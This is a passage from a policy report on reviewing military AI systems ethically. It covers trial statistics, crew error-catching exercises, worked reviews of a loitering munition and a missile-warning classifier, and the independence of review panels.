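| JSP 936 | If they use AI | If it uses AI | If it uses AI | Yes, but the ministry reviews itself |
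| Nuclear fail-safe reviews | Nuclear only | If it could affect nuclear use | Yes | Mainly safety |
| Geneva talks | Autonomous weapons, with no agreed rules yet | Probably not | No | Undecided |
| US–China statement of 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No | One principle, human control |
| Supplier limits | Whatever the contract excludes | Whatever the contract excludes | Whatever the contract excludes | Depends on the company |

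## What should an ethical review test?

No existing mechanism covers the ethics of weapons, targeting software and missile warning together, but a government could build one from published methods. The International Committee of the Red Cross published a guide to legal reviews in 2006. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the guide's method broadly accepted. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) described how nine countries, including Germany, Sweden and the United States, carry out legal reviews.

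*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) is the most practical guide to the ethical questions. It reports the results of a 2019 workshop in Canberra, Australia, attended by 104 people from 45 organisations, and is not official policy. It includes three tools. The first is a six-step checklist in which developers describe the military setting, the decisions the AI supports, how it works with its operators, the ethical framework they are using, the experts guiding them, and how they will test it. The second is a risk matrix that lists an action, a deadline and a responsible person for each ethical risk. The third is a legal and ethical plan, which the contractor also writes for larger projects with serious risks.

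Under IEEE 7000, an engineering standard from 2021, designers ask the people affected by a system what they value, rank the answers and trace each value through to the design. It became an international standard as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), but its use is voluntary. The US Department of Defense drew on it for an AI toolkit, according to the department's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. That suggests military engineers find the standard useful, but it isn't evidence that the standard makes weapons safer.

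### Two Australian trials

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) was the first formal use of the Australian method. It applied the method to an imagined command system based on a real prototype, which one operator had used to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles in a 2018 exercise. The study produced seven scenarios of what might go wrong, including conflicting information and flawed data. It also found that the Australian military lacked adequate policies on accountability, training and data. One person worked on the study full-time for about three months, which is little effort for a military project. But it was done on paper and did not measure how often anything failed.

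The other trial involved a real product, Athena AI, which is software that warns operators when a person or object may be protected from attack, for example because the person is surrendering. A 2022 paper by Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, also called *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, describes how Athena AI's developers worked through difficult cases written by a former military lawyer. Lawyers, philosophers and other experts then helped them write a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews the framework every six months and the risk matrix at every project milestone.

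These trials show that engineers can follow the method, but not that it prevents wrongful attacks. The paper on Athena AI gives no error rates, and Bornstein works for the company that makes the system. Devitt led the work on the method and helped write both studies. A stronger test would give several designs with known flaws to different review teams and count how many each team found.

### Seven questions

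Reviewers could combine these methods into seven questions:

1. What will people use the system for, where, and for how long?
2. Whom could it harm, and who will speak for them?
3. Who chose the threshold, and why?
4. What unfamiliar conditions might it meet?
5. How much time will a person have to catch a mistake?
6. What happens if its sensors disagree or it loses contact?
7. What would make the reviewers refuse it?

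A review should start with the intended use because, as Wood and colleagues point out, the context and limits of use usually matter more to whether a system is acceptable than the system itself. Reviewers should write down their grounds for refusal before testing starts, so that disappointing results are harder to explain away.

### What can clean trials prove?

Devitt and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs "but never to show their absence". Testing can, however, put a limit on how often a system is likely to fail. If it fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

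(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Wrongful attacks in 10,000 engagements at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A weapon that completes 300 trials without a wrongful attack could still carry out up to about 100 wrongful attacks in 10,000 engagements. The true figure may be far lower, even zero, but the trials can't rule out the higher one.

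A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Developers can fix the fault, but the fix creates a new version, so they must restart the count of trials.

The trials also have to resemble real use. If testers run 290 trials in clear weather and ten in dust, all without a failure, the ten dust trials are still consistent with a failure rate in dust of up to 26% (the approximation 3/*n* is less accurate when *n* is this small). Repeating one dusty scene 100 times would hardly help, because the software will probably do the same thing each time.

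Large numbers of realistic trials are expensive: if each live trial cost $10,000, 30,000 of them would cost $300 million. Simulated trials are much cheaper, but their results are only as reliable as the simulation. SIPRI has warned that some states lack the money or expertise for adequate tests, and that nobody had yet found a reliable way to test the most complex autonomous systems. It recommends that states share information about reviews. Allies that use the same version of a weapon could also pool their trials.

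### Testing the crew

If a system depends on a person to catch its mistakes, reviewers have to test that person too. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) recommends including operators in tests of AI systems. For example, reviewers can plant errors in an exercise and count how many the operators catch.

Suppose reviewers plant 50 wrong targets among the recommendations and crews catch 30. The catch rate is 60%, but with 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. If the program later makes 100 wrong recommendations, crews working as they did in the exercise might let through from 28 to 54 of them. If reviewers had planted 200 wrong targets and crews had caught 120, the interval would be about half as wide, from 53% to 67%.

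The exercise should also measure how many correct recommendations the crew rejects. It should use the same screens, workload and deadlines as real operations. Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people who expect a mistake every few minutes will look harder. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a crew has to review 5,000 to encounter 50 errors, which takes 250 hours at three minutes each. Reviewers could spread the work across many crews and report each crew's results separately, since a good average can hide one crew that misses nearly every error.

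The false alarm of November 1979 showed that exercise data must stay off live systems. Someone outside the exercise should be able to stop it. Crews should know that exercises can include deliberate errors, but not when to expect one.

### A loitering munition

Suppose an army wants a loitering munition to hunt mobile rocket launchers. The munition circles for up to 40 minutes, examines vehicles with an ordinary camera and a heat camera, and dives on any that scores above 0.90 as a launcher. An operator can cancel the attack while the radio link works, but the enemy often jams radios near the front.

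The reviewers first narrow the intended use. "Near the front" could include a village, so they ask for a map of each search area and a reason for the 40 minutes. The people at risk include anyone close to a launcher and the drivers of mobile cranes and fire engines, which can look like launchers from above. The army's own launcher crews may also be in danger. The European Defence Agency describes a fictional attack drone whose software cannot tell friend from foe because both sides use similar vehicles. Local civilians can't attend a secret review, so one reviewer, perhaps someone who has investigated civilian deaths, argues on their behalf.

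The reviewers then learn that an engineer chose 0.90 because it gave the best results on a test range. Under the threshold rule, 0.90 implies that a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, a judgement nobody in the army had made. Because the army has other ways to find launchers, a senior officer decides that 19 times is closer to its view, and the threshold rises to 0.95.

The score also has to be accurate where the munition will be used. Suppose that, at the new threshold, the software attacks 95% of the launchers it sees and 1% of other vehicles. On a test range with equal numbers of each, 99% of its attacks would hit launchers. In a district with 50 other vehicles for every launcher, only about 66% would (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50)). For the share to be at least 95%, there can be no more than five other vehicles per launcher. The reviewers can therefore allow the army to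 use the munition only where recent surveillance shows almost no other traffic.

Unfamiliar conditions include dust, snow, decoys and captured vehicles. Devitt and colleagues recommend that software output the probability that an object is, for example, a launcher, and separately whether the object belongs to any category in its training data. To test this, the reviewers present the munition with combine harvesters and other vehicles missing from that data. It should label them as unknown rather than assign them to the closest category.

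With a working link, the operator has perhaps 12 seconds to cancel an attack. That may be enough to recognise a fire engine on clear video, but not to find out who is in the house next door. If the link is jammed, the operator can't cancel the attack, so people have to settle the rules before launch. Pfaff would allow a weapon that operators can't stop only where commanders can trust it to perform at least as well as soldiers. Reviewers can check this by asking experienced drone pilots to judge the same scenes as the munition. If the pilots choose the wrong vehicle 1% of the time, reviewers need at least 300 trials without an error to show that the munition is no worse.

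If the cameras give conflicting evidence, for example if one shows a launcher but another shows no warm engine, the munition should keep circling. The object could be a decoy or a parked launcher, and waiting has little downside while there is fuel. If the link fails, the munition may finish an attack on a vehicle the operator has already marked, but it must not select a new one. If it loses sight of the marked vehicle, it should fly to an empty area chosen beforehand and disarm itself.

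The reviewers would refuse the munition if it chose new targets after losing its link, if it failed to disarm reliably, or if no senior officer would accept responsibility for the threshold. Armies sometimes hold back weapons they don't trust. According to Pfaff, the US military sent three armed ground robots to Iraq in 2007 but reportedly never used them because their guns moved when they shouldn't have.

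If the munition passes, the reviewers might approve it for 20-minute flights over areas with little traffic. The army could fairly object that enemy crews will respond by hiding their launchers in towns and will keep killing its soldiers from there. The reviewers should therefore estimate how many soldiers would die because of the limit and explain why they accept those deaths.

### A missile-warning classifier

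Suppose a nuclear-armed country wants software that combines satellite and radar data. Within 20 seconds of a detection, the software would give officers a score for how likely it is that a missile attack has begun.

Officers could use the score to decide which signals to examine first, or they could read it out to the president. The same software might be acceptable for sorting signals but far too unreliable for advising a president, so reviewers have to specify which use they are approving. Those at risk include the populations of both countries and people elsewhere who would face fallout or famine. Designers can't consult all of them, which IEEE 7000 would suggest doing, but the reviewers can at least include people who don't work for the warning network.

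The software needs two thresholds. The threshold for calling duty officers can be low, because an unnecessary call takes only a few minutes. The threshold for reporting high confidence in an attack should be much higher. Officials who know the launch policy should set that threshold rather than leave it to engineers alone, because a false report is more dangerous in a country that plans to launch on warning. They should also record how many false reports they are willing to risk.

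The software might have to handle several space launches within minutes of each other, a failing satellite, or a cyberattack that inserts false data. A large conventional war may be the hardest case, since it could involve hundreds of real missiles, none of them nuclear, when leaders already fear a nuclear attack.

Engineers can test for false alarms by running the software alongside the existing network without showing its scores to the crew. If it raises no false alarms in *T* years, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 3/*T* a year. One year without a false alarm is consistent with a rate of up to about three a year, and it would take about 30 such years to show, at the same confidence level, that the rate is no more than one a decade. Replaying old recordings would speed this up, but older satellites may have produced different kinds of data.

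Realistic trials of an attack are much rarer. Nobody has launched a large nuclear missile attack, and ordinary test launches involve few missiles and often come with advance notice. A country could not safely stage a more realistic trial, because firing dozens of missiles at once might convince a rival that a war had started. Engineers can simulate 30,000 attacks, but a perfect score would show only that the software recognises attacks like the simulated ones. An enemy's real plan is secret and may be designed to look different.

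Warning crews can practise with planted false attacks, but these take time to prepare. A crew that catches all ten planted in a year might still miss up to 26% of similar ones.

In the timeline described earlier, officers now take about three minutes to assess the first signals. If the software takes 20 seconds, they could spend the remaining two minutes and 40 seconds checking the raw data. The reviewers should write this check into the procedure, or officers may call the president sooner instead. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* proposes set points at which decision-support software must wait for a person to review its recommendation. The software should also wait when the satellites and radars disagree, withholding its combined score and showing both sets of data. This is slower, but Gaetjens and colleagues found that the most efficient algorithm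 isn't always the one that most helps the person deciding.

The reviewers would reject the classifier if its score hid disagreements between sensors, if crews could no longer do the job without it, or if test data could reach a live display. They would also reject any plan to connect it to the launch of weapons.

Reviewers could still approve a narrower role, in which the software may give people reasons to doubt a warning, such as sunlight reflecting off clouds, but may not make them more confident that an attack is real. A mistaken doubt could delay a real warning, which is serious if people need to reach shelter. But for a country whose nuclear-armed submarines would survive an attack, a delay is much less dangerous than a mistaken launch.

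### Who should do the review, and what should they see?

Reviewers should not work for the people who build the system or who need it delivered on time. This is hard to arrange, because most experts on a secret weapon work for its maker or its buyer. Roberson and colleagues report that a government laboratory was due to evaluate how well people work with Athena AI. The laboratory is independent of the company but belongs to the Australian Department of Defence, a likely customer.

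The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires one "Accountable Officer" at each stage to document and accept an AI system's risks and limits, and to pass them on to the next officer in writing. This makes it much easier to find out who accepted a threshold. But the policy's examples of these officers include capability managers and sponsors, who usually want the system in service. An independent panel could give its verdict first, and a minister who overruled it would have to explain why in writing.

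The panel also needs to see secret material, including target profiles, because a reviewer who hasn't seen a profile can't say whom it might match by mistake. It should also have the training data, all test results, including failures, and reports of past accidents. Governments should write this access into the contract, because a company may later call the data a trade secret. The demand is practical, since Roberson and colleagues report that Athena AI's makers can trace every neural network back to its training data and test results.

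Outsiders can examine secret programs if they have security clearance. Australia's intelligence watchdog, for example, conducted a preliminary inquiry in 2024 into how intelligence agencies use AI. The panel could publish the type of system, its verdict and the main limits on use, but keep the target profile secret, since enemies who knew it could disguise their launchers. The public would then have to trust the panel on the details, which is a good reason for parliament to help choose its members.

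### When should a new review start?

An approval should list the changes that would end or limit it:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor fix with the same results on recorded tests | Standard tests |
| Retrained model | New trials and new training for crews |
| New threshold, target profile or type of mission | Full review |
| New region, season or enemy tactic | Trials in the new conditions |
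| More targets or less time for each reviewer | New planted-error exercise |
| Wrongful attack, false alarm or near miss | Stop the affected use and investigate |
| End of the approval period | Full review |

Retraining creates more work for the tester because evidence from the old model doesn't automatically apply to the new one. An army that completes 3,000 clean trials and then retrains the software has no trials of the new version. It can replay the old sensor recordings, which will quickly reveal many changes. But a replay can't fully test a weapon that steers itself, because a different decision early in the flight would have changed what its cameras recorded later. Crews also have to learn the new version, since the European Defence Agency warns that its behaviour may differ from what they expect.

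Changes in use are easier to miss because no engineer has to modify the software. The Army made this kind of change when it ran the Patriot for long periods at Dhahran. Someone outside the unit should therefore compare how crews use a system with what the reviewers approved, perhaps every six months.

An approval could also run out in the middle of a battle, leaving soldiers without a weapon they depend on. A minister could extend the approval for 30 days at a time, with written reasons, while reviewers check the most dangerous changes first. If the minister keeps extending it, the panel should tell parliament.
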